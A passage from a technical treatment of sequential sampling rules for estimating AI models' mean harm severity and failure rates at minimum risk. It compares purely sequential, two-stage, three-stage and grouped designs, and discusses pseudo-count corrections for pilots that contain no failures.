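The first row is 38% of the minimum risk. That proportion doesn't shrink as items get cheaper, so risk efficiency doesn't tend to 1 with a pilot of two. With a pilot of three, the extra cost settles at the cost of a few items, so the regret stays bounded but exceeds c/2. With four or more, the extra cost vanishes in the limit. Chaturvedi reports that Starr and Woodroofe showed in 1969 that bounded regret needs at least three pilot items under squared error and at least two under absolute error. A pilot of ten is comfortably large enough for either loss, as long as the scores are close to normal.

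Hu and Zhuang checked the theory by simulation. They drew normal data with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, used a pilot of 21 and an error weight of 100, and set the cost of an observation so that n* was 100, 200 or 400. Over 10,000 runs in each case, the average number of observations came within 0.15 of n*. The regret was 0.53, 0.51 and 0.50 times the cost of an observation, so the limit is already a good guide at 100. (Their table also lists risk efficiencies slightly below 1, which their own formula rules out. The simulated regret at n* = 100 implies a value of about 1.003.)

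Their one example with a sample size near 70 uses real data. They treated the infection risk at 113 American hospitals as a complete population, with a mean of 4.355% and a standard deviation of 1.341, and sampled from it, starting with a pilot of 11. At their chosen prices, n* was about 67. The rule stopped at 70 hospitals with an estimate of 4.447%. This is a single run on data that passed a normality test, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence about its average performance.

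### Scores that are not normal

Severity scores are rarely close to normally distributed, because most responses may be harmless and a few very bad. According to De and Chattopadhyay (2015), in *Minimum Risk Point Estimation of Gini Index*, Malay Ghosh and Nitis Mukhopadhyay extended Robbins's procedure to data of unspecified distribution. In 1979 they showed that risk efficiency still tends to 1 if enough moments (averages of powers of the data) are finite, and Y. S. Chow and K. F. Yu relaxed the conditions in 1981. Scores between 0 and 1 always meet the moment condition, because their moments of every order are finite.

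These results concern squared error. Khariton and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *Distribution-free minimum risk point estimation of the mean*, extended the convergence of risk efficiency to absolute error and other powers of the error. They also ran simulations with mixture distributions, in which the data come from two or more populations. A benchmark that combines easy and hard items could well produce such data.

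A risk efficiency near 1 still allows a large regret in dollars if the evaluation is large. For squared error, Chow and Martinsek (1982) showed in *Bounded Regret of a Sequential Procedure for Estimation of the Mean* that the regret stays bounded as the weight on errors grows. Their result doesn't assume a particular type of distribution, but it does require conditions on the distribution's moments and on the size of the pilot.

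Adam Martinsek found the limit itself in 1983. It depends on two properties of the distribution. Skewness, g, is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by σ³, and it is zero for symmetric data. Kurtosis, K, is the average fourth power of the deviation divided by σ⁴, and it is large when extreme values are common. Under squared error the regret divided by c tends to

2 − ¾(K − 1) + 2g².

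Normal data have g = 0 and K = 3, which gives one half again.

Skewness in either direction raises the regret. When a few scores are very high and most are low, a sample that happens to miss the high ones has both a low mean and a low standard deviation, so the rule tends to stop while the estimate is too low. High kurtosis lowers the regret. An extreme score pulls the sample mean away from the true mean, but it also raises S, so the evaluator tests more items in the samples that need them most. A fixed plan cannot adjust to the sample in this way, even if the evaluator knows σ, and for symmetric data with K above about 3.7 the regret is negative, so the sequential rule does better than the best fixed sample size.

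Regret can be negative for normal data too if the evaluator changes the procedure. In *A Sequential Procedure with Asymptotically Negative Regret for Estimating a Normal Mean*, Takada (1992) constructed a procedure whose limiting regret is negative if the true mean is zero and the same as usual otherwise. Because regret improves only at zero, the procedure is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't already have a good guess at the mean.

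In a constructed example, 70% of responses have a severity score of 0, 20% score 0.5 and 10% score 1. The mean is 0.2, σ is 0.33, the skewness is 1.40 and the kurtosis is 3.61. Under squared error, n* is about 80 and the minimum risk is about $15,900. Martinsek's formula gives a regret of about four items, or $400, which is eight times the figure for normally distributed scores but only 2.5% of the minimum risk.

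But that $400 is badly misleading with a pilot of ten, because there is a 2.8% chance that all ten responses score 0. S and the target are then both zero, so the evaluator stops and reports a mean severity of zero. The error of 0.2 costs $230,400 at the constructed price, which adds about $6,500 to the expected loss. Under normality the probability of such a coincidence falls to zero in the limit, but here it stays at 2.8% however cheap the items are. This is why the distribution-free theorems need a pilot that grows with the evaluation. A pilot of 20 reduces the expected loss from this cause to about $180, and a pilot of 30 to about $5. Pass-or-fail results are even more vulnerable because they allow only two scores.

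De and Chattopadhyay describe another safeguard, which is to add a small term to the estimated standard deviation. Applied to a mean under squared error, their rule stops when

n ≥ √(A/c) × (Sₙ + n^(−h)),

where h is between 0 and ½. The extra term disappears as n grows, so it does not affect the limit. At the constructed prices with h = 0.49, an evaluator who saw nothing but zeros would test 40 items before stopping. The protection is not free. With the severity distribution above, testing would typically stop near 105 items instead of 80, which raises the risk by about 4%. A smaller h would add more items.

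The same authors simulated the rule without the extra term on skewed data. They estimated the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, using incomes drawn from exponential, gamma and lognormal distributions and a pilot of ten. The best sample sizes ranged from 153 to 204. Over 5,000 runs for each distribution, the average number of incomes sampled was within 1% of the best size, but individual runs varied widely. The longest run sampled 319 incomes when the best size was 204. These simulations support the rule for skewed scores on a continuous scale, but they don't test it on tied scores, because two simulated incomes are almost never equal.

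An evaluator could also replace Sₙ with another measure of spread. Hu and Mukhopadhyay, in *Second-order asymptotics in a class of purely sequential minimum risk point estimation* (2019), derived the regret for a general class of such measures, assuming normal data. They considered the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the sample mean) and Gini's mean difference (the average distance between two observations), each multiplied by a constant so that it estimates σ. A single extreme score affects these measures less than it affects Sₙ, because they don't square the distances. By the variance calculation above, using them with normal data would raise the regret only from $50 to about $57 and $51, respectively. But the constants are right only for normal data. With the constructed severity distribution, the mean absolute deviation would settle about 6% above σ and Gini's mean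 difference about 20% below it, and testing more items would not remove these errors.

### Stopping under Linex loss

Under Linex loss the evaluator has to estimate σ both to decide when to stop and to calculate the shift. In the run traced earlier, stopping at 66 items with S at 0.272 and a = −50 would give a shift of 50 × 0.074/132, or about 0.028. A sample mean of 0.31 would become an estimate of 0.338.

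Takada and Nagao derived the regret for normal data, including for several means estimated at once. For a single mean and a pilot of at least four items, the regret with the shifted estimate tends to c/2, as it does under squared error, so estimating the shift as well as the sample size adds no regret in the limit. They also allow the target sample size to be multiplied by a factor such as 1 + 3/n, which adds about three items on average. The limiting regret stays at c/2 because a few extra items barely change the expected total loss near its minimum.

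The limit is less accurate here than under squared error. Error in the estimated shift adds a term to the regret that Takada and Nagao show is negligible when items are very cheap. At the constructed prices, with σ = 0.3 and n* = 72, that term is about $156, three times the limit of $50. The total regret is about $200, or the cost of two items, which is still small compared with the minimum risk of $14,400.

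Leaving out the shift does far more harm, as the earlier figures for the example show. In *Sequential point estimation of normal mean under LINEX loss function* (2000), Takada showed that a sequential procedure that reports the plain sample mean is asymptotically inadmissible, meaning that another procedure does at least as well in the limit for every true mean and variance, and better for some. Takada and Nagao extended the result to several means, using the same stopping rule with and without the shift. Because both versions test the same items, the whole improvement comes from changing the reported figure, at no extra cost to the evaluator.

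Mukhopadhyay and Banerjee (2019), in *Sequential minimum risk point estimation (MRPE) methodology for a normal mean*, developed the Linex problem further, again for normal data with unknown variance. They proved limits for both the ratio of the risks and the finer differences, and their simulations supported nearly all of these results at small, medium and large values of n*. The results offer less support for skewed scores, because the size of the Linex shift is derived from the normal distribution. A decision-maker with a Linex loss should simulate the whole procedure on plausible score distributions before fixing the pilot size and the shift.

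## Testing in two stages, three stages or batches

Purely sequential sampling is slow when each item takes hours to run. In the constructed example, where n* is 72 and the pilot has 10 items, the evaluator waits for about 63 rounds of results, one for the pilot and one for each later item. If an item takes three hours, that is nearly eight days. But many copies of an agent can usually work at the same time, so a batch of 62 items takes little longer than its slowest item. Running the pilot and then the other 62 items as a single batch would take about six hours.

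Let d be the cost of one round, however many items it contains. It covers the staff time needed to check the results and start the next batch, and any loss from the delay. The total to minimize is then

expected loss from error + c × items + d × rounds.

The last term is constant for a given number of rounds, so it affects how many rounds are worth having but not n*. The calculations below assume normally distributed severity scores with σ = 0.3 and use squared-error loss unless stated otherwise.

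### Two stages

Stein's idea of using a pilot to set the size of a second sample carries over directly to minimum-risk estimation:

1. Test a pilot of m items at once and calculate Sₘ.
2. Calculate the target, Sₘ√(A/c), and round it up.
3. If the target is no larger than m, stop. Otherwise test the missing items in one batch.
4. Report the mean of all the items.

In the run traced earlier, S was 0.35 after 10 items. The squared-error target is 240 × 0.35 = 84 items, so the evaluator would test 74 more in one batch. If S then settled near 0.27, as it did in that run, about 65 items would have been enough, and the evaluator would have tested 19 too many.

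The average cost of relying on a short pilot follows from the expression for risk efficiency under normality, ½E[N/n*] + ½E[n*/N]. Ignoring rounding and the floor at m, N/n* is simply Sₘ/σ. With ν = m − 1, the two averages are

E[Sₘ/σ] = √(2/ν) Γ((ν+1)/2)/Γ(ν/2) and

E[σ/Sₘ] = √(ν/2) Γ((ν−1)/2)/Γ(ν/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a pilot of 10 they are 0.973 and 1.094, so the risk is 1.033 times the minimum. The table also gives the increase under absolute error, by the same method:

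| Pilot size | Squared error | In the example | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no finite bound | – | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | $4,740 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | $1,390 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 3.3% | $480 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 1.4% | $210 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 0.9% | $130 | 0.2% |

With a pilot of two, the average of σ/Sₘ is infinite because the two scores can be almost equal, which makes Sₘ close to zero. In practice the risk is finite because the evaluator has tested at least two items, but at n* = 72 it is still about 2.2 times the minimum, and the multiple grows with n*. The increase is smaller for absolute error, as it was for purely sequential sampling.

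Cheaper items do not reduce these percentage gaps. If c falls while the pilot stays at 10, n* grows but the distribution of Sₘ/σ stays the same, so the size of the second batch is wrong by the same percentage as before. The risk stays 3.3% above the minimum, however large the evaluation. The excess is about cn*/(2(m − 1)) dollars, the cost of n*/(2(m − 1)) items. That number of items grows in proportion to n*, whereas purely sequential sampling has a regret of about half an item at any large n*.

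Modified two-stage procedures let the pilot grow with the evaluation. Sarkar, Rayapolu and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *A Three-Stage PCA Procedure for Sequentially Arriving High-Dimensional Data*, use a pilot of

m = (A/c)^(1/(2δ)), with δ greater than 1.

The setting is principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements by a few combinations of them, but the risk has the familiar form of a variance term divided by n plus a cost per observation. Since n* is proportional to (A/c)^(1/2), the pilot size m grows without limit as A/c increases, but the pilot becomes a smaller share of the total sample. The growing pilot makes the ratio of the risks tend to 1, but it does not keep the regret bounded, because n*/m still grows.

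This formula sets the pilot's rate of growth but is little help in choosing its size for a particular evaluation. In the example, A/c is 57,600, and with the δ of 1.2 that Sarkar and colleagues use in their simulations, the formula gives a pilot of 97 items, which is more than n*. If the evaluator scored severity from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, A/c would be 5.76 and the formula would give a pilot of three items.

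A lower bound on σ helps the evaluator choose a better pilot size. If earlier evaluations make it safe to assume that σ is at least 0.15, then n* is at least 240 × 0.15 = 36, and the evaluator can test 36 items at once without overshooting. The pilot is then a fixed share of n*, which keeps the regret bounded, at about the cost of one item if σ is really 0.3. Even without a firm bound, a large pilot is worthwhile because overshooting slightly costs little. If the evaluator tests 30 items and σ turns out to be 0.1, n* is 24 and the six unnecessary items raise the risk by $120.

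### Three stages

Peter Hall proposed an extra stage in 1981. According to the abstract of Hall (1981), *Asymptotic Theory of Triple Sampling for Sequential Estimation of a Mean*, it combines the simplicity of Stein's method with the efficiency of fully sequential sampling. Hall was constructing confidence intervals of fixed width, and Nitis Mukhopadhyay adapted the method to point estimation in 1985. With a fraction ρ between 0 and 1, which the evaluator chooses beforehand, the procedure is:

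1. Test a pilot of m items and calculate Sₘ.
2. Multiply the target, Sₘ√(A/c), by ρ. Test enough items in one batch to bring the total up to that number. If the pilot is already that large, skip this batch.
3. Recalculate S from all the items so far, and use it to calculate a new target.
4. Test whatever is still missing in a last batch, and report the mean of all the items.

With ρ = ½ and S = 0.35 after the pilot, the first target is again 84, but the evaluator pauses halfway, at 42 items, to re-estimate S. If S is then 0.28, the new target is 68, so the last batch has 26 items. The pilot's error affects only the size of the middle batch.

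The last target depends on a standard deviation calculated from about ρn* items, so its percentage error shrinks as n* grows, which doesn't happen with a fixed pilot. The variance of N is about n*/(2ρ), and the regret tends to c/(2ρ), or the cost of one item when ρ is ½. In the example, with a pilot of 10, a numerical calculation gives a regret of roughly $140, compared with $480 for the two-stage rule with the same pilot. The $140 is above the $100 limit because an unusually low Sₘ makes the middle batch small as well. Sarkar and colleagues find the same pattern in their problem, where the bound on the two-stage rule's excess risk contains the factor n*/m and the third stage removes it.

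A low ρ leaves too few items for the second estimate of σ, while a high ρ risks making the middle batch larger than n*. With a pilot of 10 items, the chance of exceeding n* in this way is about 1 in 25,000 at ρ = 0.5, 3% at 0.7 and 12% at 0.8. In *Triple Stage Point Estimation for the Exponential Location Parameter*, Hamdy, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (1988) simulated fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for estimating a product's minimum lifetime. Low fractions led to too few observations when n* was small, and high fractions led to too many when n* was large. Hamdy and colleagues strongly recommend a fraction of one half, with a pilot of 10 or 20.

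Their simulations also show a problem with the procedure as they word it. The investigator stops after the pilot if ρ times the first target is no larger than the pilot, even though the full target may be much larger. With n* = 50, a pilot of 20 and ρ = 0.3, the middle target is around 15, so most runs ended with the pilot and the average number of observations was 25, half of what was necessary. Step 2 above avoids this by skipping the middle batch in that case and going on to the second calculation.

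Yousef, Kimber and Hamdy describe the same early stop in *Sensitivity of Normal-based Triple Sampling Sequential Point Estimation to the Normality Assumption*. With normal data, n* = 24, a pilot of 15 and ρ = ½, 77% of their runs ended at the pilot. At n* = 76, close to the example, the procedure worked well: over 50,000 runs it used 74.9 observations on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3, compared with the theoretical 8.7.

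They also ask what happens when the data are not normal, and conclude that the regret of three-stage sampling depends on kurtosis but not on skewness. Their own simulations make this doubtful. For exponential data, which are strongly skewed, their formula predicts a regret of −1.5 observations. At n* = 500 the simulated regret was 9.8, with a standard error of about 3. Yousef and colleagues put the discrepancy down to the small pilot, but hardly any runs of that size ended at the pilot. A more likely reason is that the formula omits the link between the sample mean and the sample variance in skewed data. Expanding the risk with that link included gives

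regret/c → (K − 1)/(4ρ) − (K − 3) + 2g²,

where K is the kurtosis and g the skewness. At ρ = 1 this is Martinsek's formula for purely sequential sampling. For exponential data at ρ = ½ it gives 6, which the simulation can accommodate. For the skewed severity scores constructed earlier it gives about 4.6 items, or $460, compared with $400 for testing one item at a time. So skewness raises the regret of both procedures, and batches add little to it. (Neither figure includes the loss from pilots in which every response scores zero.)

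### Accelerated and grouped testing

Two other ways of saving rounds keep the repeated checks of the sequential rule but make fewer of them. Accelerated sampling, another proposal of Hall's, from 1983, checks after every item for part of the way and then finishes in one batch:

1. Test a pilot of m items.
2. Test one item at a time until n ≥ ρSₙ√(A/c).
3. Divide the n reached in step 2 by ρ, round up, and test the missing items in one batch.

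Group sampling keeps the original stopping rule but tests k items between checks:

1. Test a pilot of m items.
2. Test k items at once until n ≥ Sₙ√(A/c).

*Accelerated Group Sequential Sampling* (Hu and Zhuang, 2025) combines accelerated and group sampling in one scheme. The evaluator tests k items at a time until n ≥ ρSₙ√(A/c), then divides n by ρ to get the total sample size and tests the remaining items in one batch. Setting k to 1 gives accelerated sampling, setting ρ to 1 gives group sampling, and setting both to 1 gives the purely sequential rule.

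The number of checks falls by roughly 1 − ρ/k. With ρ = 0.5 and k = 10, the reduction is 95%, because the evaluator checks only every tenth item and only for the first half of the sample. The reduction is smaller in a small evaluation, because the pilot and the final batch take up a larger share of it. At n* = 72 with a pilot of 11, the scheme needs about 5 rounds instead of the 62 needed for one-at-a-time testing, a reduction of 92%.

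In return, the evaluator usually tests a few items too many. A group can take the total up to k − 1 items past the stopping point, and dividing by ρ makes the overshoot larger. Hu and Zhuang prove that, for large n*, the average excess over n* lies between η/ρ and η/ρ + 1, where η depends on k and on the type of problem. For a normal mean under squared error, η is −0.12 at k = 1, 1.99 at k = 5 and 4.50 at k = 10. So with ρ = 0.5 and k = 10, the evaluator tests 9 to 10 extra items on average.

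These items cost $900 to $1,000 in the example, but they also make the estimate more accurate, which offsets most of that cost. As items get cheaper, the regret tends to c/(2ρ), which is $100, whatever the group size. At n* = 72 that limit is too low. Adding the effect of the overshoot to the variance of N gives a regret of about $230, still under 2% of the minimum risk.

Hu and Zhuang simulated groups of up to 5, with the same normal data, pilot of 21 and prices as in their earlier runs. For n* = 100, testing one observation at a time took 80 rounds and had a regret of 0.53 observations. With ρ = 0.5 and k = 5, testing took 8 rounds and used 103.9 observations on average, and the regret was 1.22. For n* = 400, the rounds fell from 380 to 38 and the regret was 1.04. The average excess was below 5 observations in every case. Because the simulations didn't include k = 10, the figures for that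 group size rest on the theorem, although the same method of adding in the overshoot gives a regret of 1.19 where the simulation gave 1.22.

On their hospital data, where n* was about 67, one run of each of the nine combinations of ρ and k stopped at between 54 and 77 hospitals. The purely sequential run stopped at 70 hospitals after 60 rounds, and the run with ρ = 0.5 and k = 5 stopped at 62 after 6 rounds. The nine infection risk estimates were all within 0.03 percentage points of one another.

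A related design is to test items in groups at first and one at a time near the end. Rajput and Joshi (2026), in *A minimum-risk and cost-efficient two-sample sequential testing framework*, use it to compare the shortest intervals between episodes of heavy rain at two weather stations. This design avoids the overshoot, but the slow one-at-a-time testing comes when the evaluator already has most of the results. With ρ = 0.5 and k = 10, it would still take about 40 rounds in the example.

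### A ceiling on the risk

Some evaluators have a limit on the loss they can accept from estimation error, and want to meet it with as few items as possible. Statisticians call this the bounded-risk problem. Under squared error, keeping the expected loss Aσ²/n at or below a ceiling w takes

n = Aσ²/w

items. The ceiling is in effect a limit on the standard error, so bounded risk is a form of estimation to a stated precision, and the price of an item again plays no part. With a ceiling of $7,200 the example needs 72 items, as before. If σ were 0.6 on some wider scale, the bounded-risk number would be 288 and the minimum-risk number 144.

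An advantage of two-stage sampling is that it can keep the expected loss at or below the ceiling w for any σ, without relying on very large samples, if scores are normal and the pilot has at least four items. If the evaluator simply replaces σ² with Sₘ², the expected loss can be up to (m − 1)/(m − 3) times w, or 1.29 times w for a pilot of 10. Multiplying the target sample size by the same factor corrects this exactly. The corrected design needs about 93 items on average with a pilot of 10, or 77 with a pilot of 30, instead of 72.

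Three-stage sampling needs fewer extra items, but its guarantee is only approximate, and the early stop described above is more harmful. In the simulation by Hamdy and colleagues with n* = 50, a pilot of 20 and ρ = 0.3, the average loss was about 5.7, against a ceiling of 1. With ρ = 0.7, the average loss was about 1.2.

Statisticians have also built two-stage and three-stage procedures that keep the risk below a ceiling under Linex loss, again for a normal mean with unknown variance, and have compared them with purely sequential sampling at moderate sample sizes. With the shift applied, the expected loss is a²bσ²/(2n), so the best number of items is a²bσ²/(2w), which is also 72 at the constructed prices and a ceiling of $7,200. But an unlucky pilot costs much more than under squared error. About 1.3% of 10-item pilots give an S of σ/2 or less. At exactly σ/2, the two-stage rule without a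 correction stops at 18 items, where the expected loss is $28,800 under squared error and about $128,000 under Linex. The Linex figure is that high even if the evaluator recalculates the shift from all 18 items, because S is still likely to be too low and the shift too small. An evaluator with a Linex loss therefore needs a longer pilot than the earlier table suggests.

### How many rounds are worth paying for

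Hu and Zhuang leave the cost of a round out of their loss function. Including it would make the best number and sizes of groups depend on the data, a case they leave to future work. But they point out that with any positive cost per round, the saving from fewer rounds eventually outweighs the bounded cost of the extra items.

Research on hypothesis tests has gone further. *Group sequential hypothesis tests with variable group sizes* (2022) traces this work back to Ehrenfeld, who in 1972 used dynamic programming (working backwards from the last decision) to find the best plan for any cost function. *Asymptotically Optimal Multistage Tests of Simple Hypotheses* (Bartroff, 2007) assigns a cost of c to each observation and d to each stage. In the basic version of the problem, sampling continues until a running total crosses a boundary. The ratio d/c determines the best number of stages. If d/c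 is far larger than the square root of the distance to the boundary, one large stage is best, and smaller ratios justify more stages. Each stage should be roughly the square root of the size of the one before, up to a logarithmic factor, so the first covers most of the distance and the later ones correct the remaining error. In simulated tests of a success probability, this design did substantially better than groups of constant size.

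A similar comparison works for estimation. In the example with a pilot of 10, a third stage reduces the regret from $480 to $140, so it is worth adding if a round costs less than about $340. Going from three rounds to 63 saves only another $90, which is worthwhile only if a round costs less than $1.50. If the evaluator can afford a pilot of 30, two stages have a regret of $130 and a third would save almost nothing.

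Suppose each round costs $150 for an hour of an engineer's time. Two rounds with a pilot of 30 items then add about $430 to the minimum risk of $14,400. A fixed plan needs only one round, but it is cheaper only if its number of items is within about 20% of n*, which requires the evaluator to already know σ about that accurately. The table compares the procedures at the same prices, with ρ = 0.5 and k = 10 where they apply. The added cost is the regret plus $150 per round.

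| Procedure | Rounds | Average items beyond n* | Added cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely sequential | 63 | about 0 | $9,500 | Expensive items that finish in minutes, with automatic checks |
| Accelerated | 28 | 0 to 1 | $4,300 | One-at-a-time testing with a deadline |
| Groups of 10 | 7 or 8 | 4 to 5 | $1,200 | Room for only ten parallel runs |
| Accelerated groups of 10 | 5 | 9 to 10 | $970 | Large evaluations with cheap rounds |
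| Three-stage, pilot of 10 | 3 | about −1 | $590 | Slow items and little idea of σ |
| Two-stage, pilot of 10 | 2 | −1 to −2 | $780 | Very slow items, or a pilot that cannot be larger |
| Two-stage, pilot of 30 | 2 | about 0 | $430 | Slow items and an n* that is probably above 30 |

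## Pass-or-fail results and stopping after too few failures

A pilot of pass-or-fail results often contains no failures. As with a pilot of all-zero severity scores, the target sample size is then zero, so the evaluator stops and reports a failure rate of 0%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this in a pilot of m items is (1 − p)^m. With 10 items, the chance is 35% when the true rate is 10%, and 60% when it is 5%. An evaluator who ran 10-item pilots on twenty models, each with a true rate of 10%, would expect to report a rate of 0% for about seven of them.

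At the constructed prices, reporting a 0% failure rate when the true rate is 10% costs $50,000 under absolute-error loss and $57,600 under squared-error loss. Pilots with no failures occur 35% of the time, so they alone contribute an expected loss of $17,400 or $20,100, compared with minimum total risks of about $21,000 and $14,400. Under Linex loss, the same mistake costs $656,000 and contributes $229,000 to the expected loss. The upward shift in the Linex estimate is meant to protect against underestimates, but it is proportional to the sample variance, which is zero when a pilot has no failures.

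Bhattacharya and Mallik (1972), in *Asymptotic Normality of the Stopping Times of Some Sequential Procedures*, trace the fault to the derivation of the rule. Testing one more item lowers the expected squared error by p(1 − p)/(n(n + 1)) and is worthwhile while that reduction exceeds c/A. Putting the observed rate in place of p gives a rule that always stops after the first item, because the observed rate is then either 0 or 1 and the estimated reduction is zero. If the evaluator requires at least k items, the rule still stops at k with probability p^k + (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k results are the same.

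That probability doesn't depend on prices, so the expected loss from clean pilots grows in proportion to A, while the minimum risk under squared error grows only as √A. Risk efficiency therefore gets worse without limit as the evaluation gets larger.

If the pilot contains a single failure, the absolute-error rule cannot stop before item 45, because the sample variance is 1/n while the sample contains exactly one failure. So an evaluation with a pilot of 10 items ends either at item 10 or at item 45 or later.

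### The bias towards a safer model

A simplified rule shows what this does to the average report. Suppose the evaluator stops at 10 items if there is no failure and otherwise goes on to 70. At a true rate of 10%, the first case has probability 0.349 and gives an estimate of zero. In the second case the first ten items contain 1.54 failures on average and the other sixty contain 6, which gives an average estimate of 10.8%. The overall average is

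0.349 × 0 + 0.651 × 10.8% = 7.0%.

The rule therefore understates the failure rate by three percentage points on average. Its total risk is about $31,400 under absolute error (roughly 1.5 times the minimum) and $29,800 under squared error (roughly 2.1 times the minimum).

The bias has a general formula. If N is the number of items tested and p̂ the reported rate, the number of failures is p̂N. Wald's identity states that this number averages p × E[N], provided that the decision to stop uses only results already seen. Since E[p̂N] is also E[p̂]E[N] + Cov(p̂, N), it follows that

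E[p̂] − p = −Cov(p̂, N)/E[N].

In the simplified case the covariance is 1.47 and the average number of items is 49.1, which gives −0.030 again. The covariance is positive because samples with more failures run longer. This holds for all the stopping rules described so far when the true rate is well below one half, since a higher observed rate then means a higher estimated variance and a higher target. Models with low failure rates will on average look safer than they are. (For a model that fails nearly always, the bias runs the other way, towards 100%.)

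Clinical trials with early stopping have the same bias. *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial* describes a cancer trial designed to stop after 12 patients if at most one responded to the drug, and otherwise to recruit 23 more. If the true response rate were 10%, the observed rate would average 7.7%. This bias makes a drug look less effective than it is, but when the outcome is a model's failure, it makes the model look safer than it is.

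Statisticians can correct such a bias afterward. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* explains a standard method, which takes any unbiased estimate, such as the first result alone, and averages it over all the orders of results that would have led to the same final count. In the simplified case, an evaluator who had continued and seen 7 failures in 70 items would report 14.8% instead of 10%. After a clean pilot, the evaluator would still report 0%. The reports would then average exactly 10%, but 35% of evaluations would still miss the problem, offset by inflated estimates from the rest. To miss the problem less often, the evaluator has to change the stopping rule.

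### Three ways to prevent an early stop

The simplest change is a larger pilot. To keep the chance of a pilot with no failures below 1%, an evaluator needs 44 items at a true failure rate of 10%, 90 at 5% and 228 at 2%. Under absolute error, the usual formula gives best total sample sizes of about 71, 57 and 43 at those rates, so at 5% and below the pilot alone would be larger than the whole evaluation should be.

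Another change is to add a term that shrinks as n grows. De and Chattopadhyay, for example, add n^(−h) to the standard deviation. With h = 0.49 and absolute-error loss, a run with no failures then continues to item 46. But the term is still large when failures do occur, and at a true failure rate of 10% it raises the typical sample from 71 items to about 88.

Adding 1/n to the variance increases the sample size less. A run with no failures then has the same variance as a run with one failure, so it ends at item 45, while the typical sample at a 10% failure rate rises only to about 74. *Minimum risk point estimation of two-stage procedure for mean* (Choi, 2009) uses a term of this form, 1/m, in a two-stage rule for pass-or-fail data. Its loss function divides the error by p(1 − p) before squaring it, which makes the best sample size larger when failures are rare. Without the added term, a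 pilot with no failures would therefore require infinitely many items.

Choi's simulations show that a rule can avoid nonsensical targets and still set a poor one. At a true rate of 1%, with a best sample size of 100 and a pilot of 20, the rule tested only 42 items on average. About 82% of pilots at that rate and size contain no failures, and the rule then stops at 45 items in total. The reported spread of the estimates implies a risk about 1.4 times the minimum, although Choi presents the smaller samples as an advantage over a fixed sample.

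The third change is to add pseudo-counts, which are imaginary failures and passes that enter the stopping rule but not the reported rate. With one of each, the rule uses (failures + 1)/(n + 2) in place of the observed rate. After n clean items the estimated variance is (n + 1)/(n + 2)². The absolute-error rule stops when

n ≥ (1,994.7 × √(n + 1)/(n + 2))^(2/3),

which first happens at item 44. With two of each, a clean run ends at item 52. Bhattacharya and Mallik study a version with half a failure and half a pass, which they credit to Smith (1971).

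The table compares these changes under absolute-error loss at the constructed prices. The "typical sample" is the size at which the rule stops if the observed rate is exactly 10%.

| Change to the rule | End of a clean run | Chance of a clean run at 10% | Chance at 2% | Typical sample at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, pilot of 10 | 10 | 35% | 82% | 71 |
| Pilot of 30 | 30 | 4.2% | 55% | 71 |
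| Half a failure and half a pass | 38 | 1.8% | 46% | 72 |
| One failure and one pass | 44 | 1.0% | 41% | 73 |
| 1/n added to the variance | 45 | 0.9% | 40% | 74 |
| n^(−0.49) added to the standard deviation | 46 | 0.8% | 39% | 88 |
| Two failures and two passes | 52 | 0.4% | 35% | 75 |

Pseudo-counts give almost the same protection as the added terms and hardly lengthen an ordinary evaluation. The number of imaginary failures matters much more than the number of imaginary passes. For example, with one imaginary failure and nine imaginary passes, a run with no observed failures ends at item 43 instead of 44. An evaluator should therefore justify the number of imaginary failures before testing begins.

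With one failure and one pass added, the average reported rate at a true rate of 10% is 9.6% by exact calculation, compared with 7.0% under the simplified rule. At a true rate of 2%, the average reported rate is about 1.8%. The bias is now small, but at 2% four in ten evaluations still end without a failure.

Linex loss calls for larger pseudo-counts than squared error does. With one pseudo-failure and one pseudo-pass added, a run with no failures ends at item 38, as under squared error. The pseudo-counts also restore some of the shift, so the evaluator would report 1.6% instead of zero. But at a true rate of 10%, such runs still occur 1.8% of the time and add about $5,200 to the expected loss, over a third of the minimum risk. With two of each added, a run with no failures ends at item 47, the evaluator reports 2.0%, and these runs add about $1,600 to the expected loss.

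### What earlier rules for proportions minimise

Published rules for estimating a proportion sequentially have different aims. Some minimise squared error plus the cost of items, as in the running example. Others minimise a relative error plus that cost, and a third group is designed to produce an interval of a given width with as few items as possible.

Smith's rule, as Bhattacharya and Mallik present it, belongs to the first group. They prove that as items get cheaper, the number tested divided by n* tends to 1, and that the number tested is approximately normally distributed unless p is exactly one half. At the constructed prices and a true rate of 10%, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 11 items around 72, nearly twice the figure for normal scores. At a true rate of one half, the distribution is lopsided because n* is then at its maximum, and the rule never tests more than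 an item or two beyond that maximum.

In *Bayesian Sequential Estimation*, Alvo (1977) puts a prior on the unknown quantity and uses squared error plus cost as the loss, for a broad class of distributions. Alvo shows that a simple stopping rule has an excess risk of at most order c, meaning the cost of some fixed number of items. That is reassuring for large evaluations, but the fixed number may not be small compared with 70.

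Medin, Murray-Bruce and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Binomial and Negative Binomial*, work on the same loss for a practical purpose. In the imaging systems they consider, each pulse of light either produces a detection or doesn't, and the brightness of a pixel depends on the probability of a detection. Their prior is a beta distribution, whose two parameters act as pseudo-counts. Adding one failure and one pass corresponds to a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With k failures in n items, their simplest rule continues while

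(k + 1)(n − k + 1)/((n + 2)²(n + 3)²)

is at least a chosen threshold. This expression is the expected reduction in squared error from one more item, so for minimum-risk estimation the threshold is c/A. At the constructed prices, a clean run ends at item 36.

Medin and colleagues compared this rule with the best possible one, which they found by working backwards from the last trial. This rule's expected squared error was at most 0.02% higher, so an evaluator with a beta prior loses very little accuracy by looking only one item ahead.

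They also measured how much an adaptive rule reduces error compared with a fixed sample that has the same average number of trials. Under a uniform prior, the fixed sample's mean squared error was only about 1.05 times that of the adaptive rule. Even someone who knew each true rate in advance could reduce the fixed sample's error by a factor of at most 1.08. The gain is larger when most rates are close to zero and a few are not. For a test image with detection probabilities between 0.1% and 10.1%, the limit with known rates was 1.69. In an AI evaluation, adaptive testing would therefore be more useful when the evaluator covers many categories of request and expects the model to fail often in only a few.

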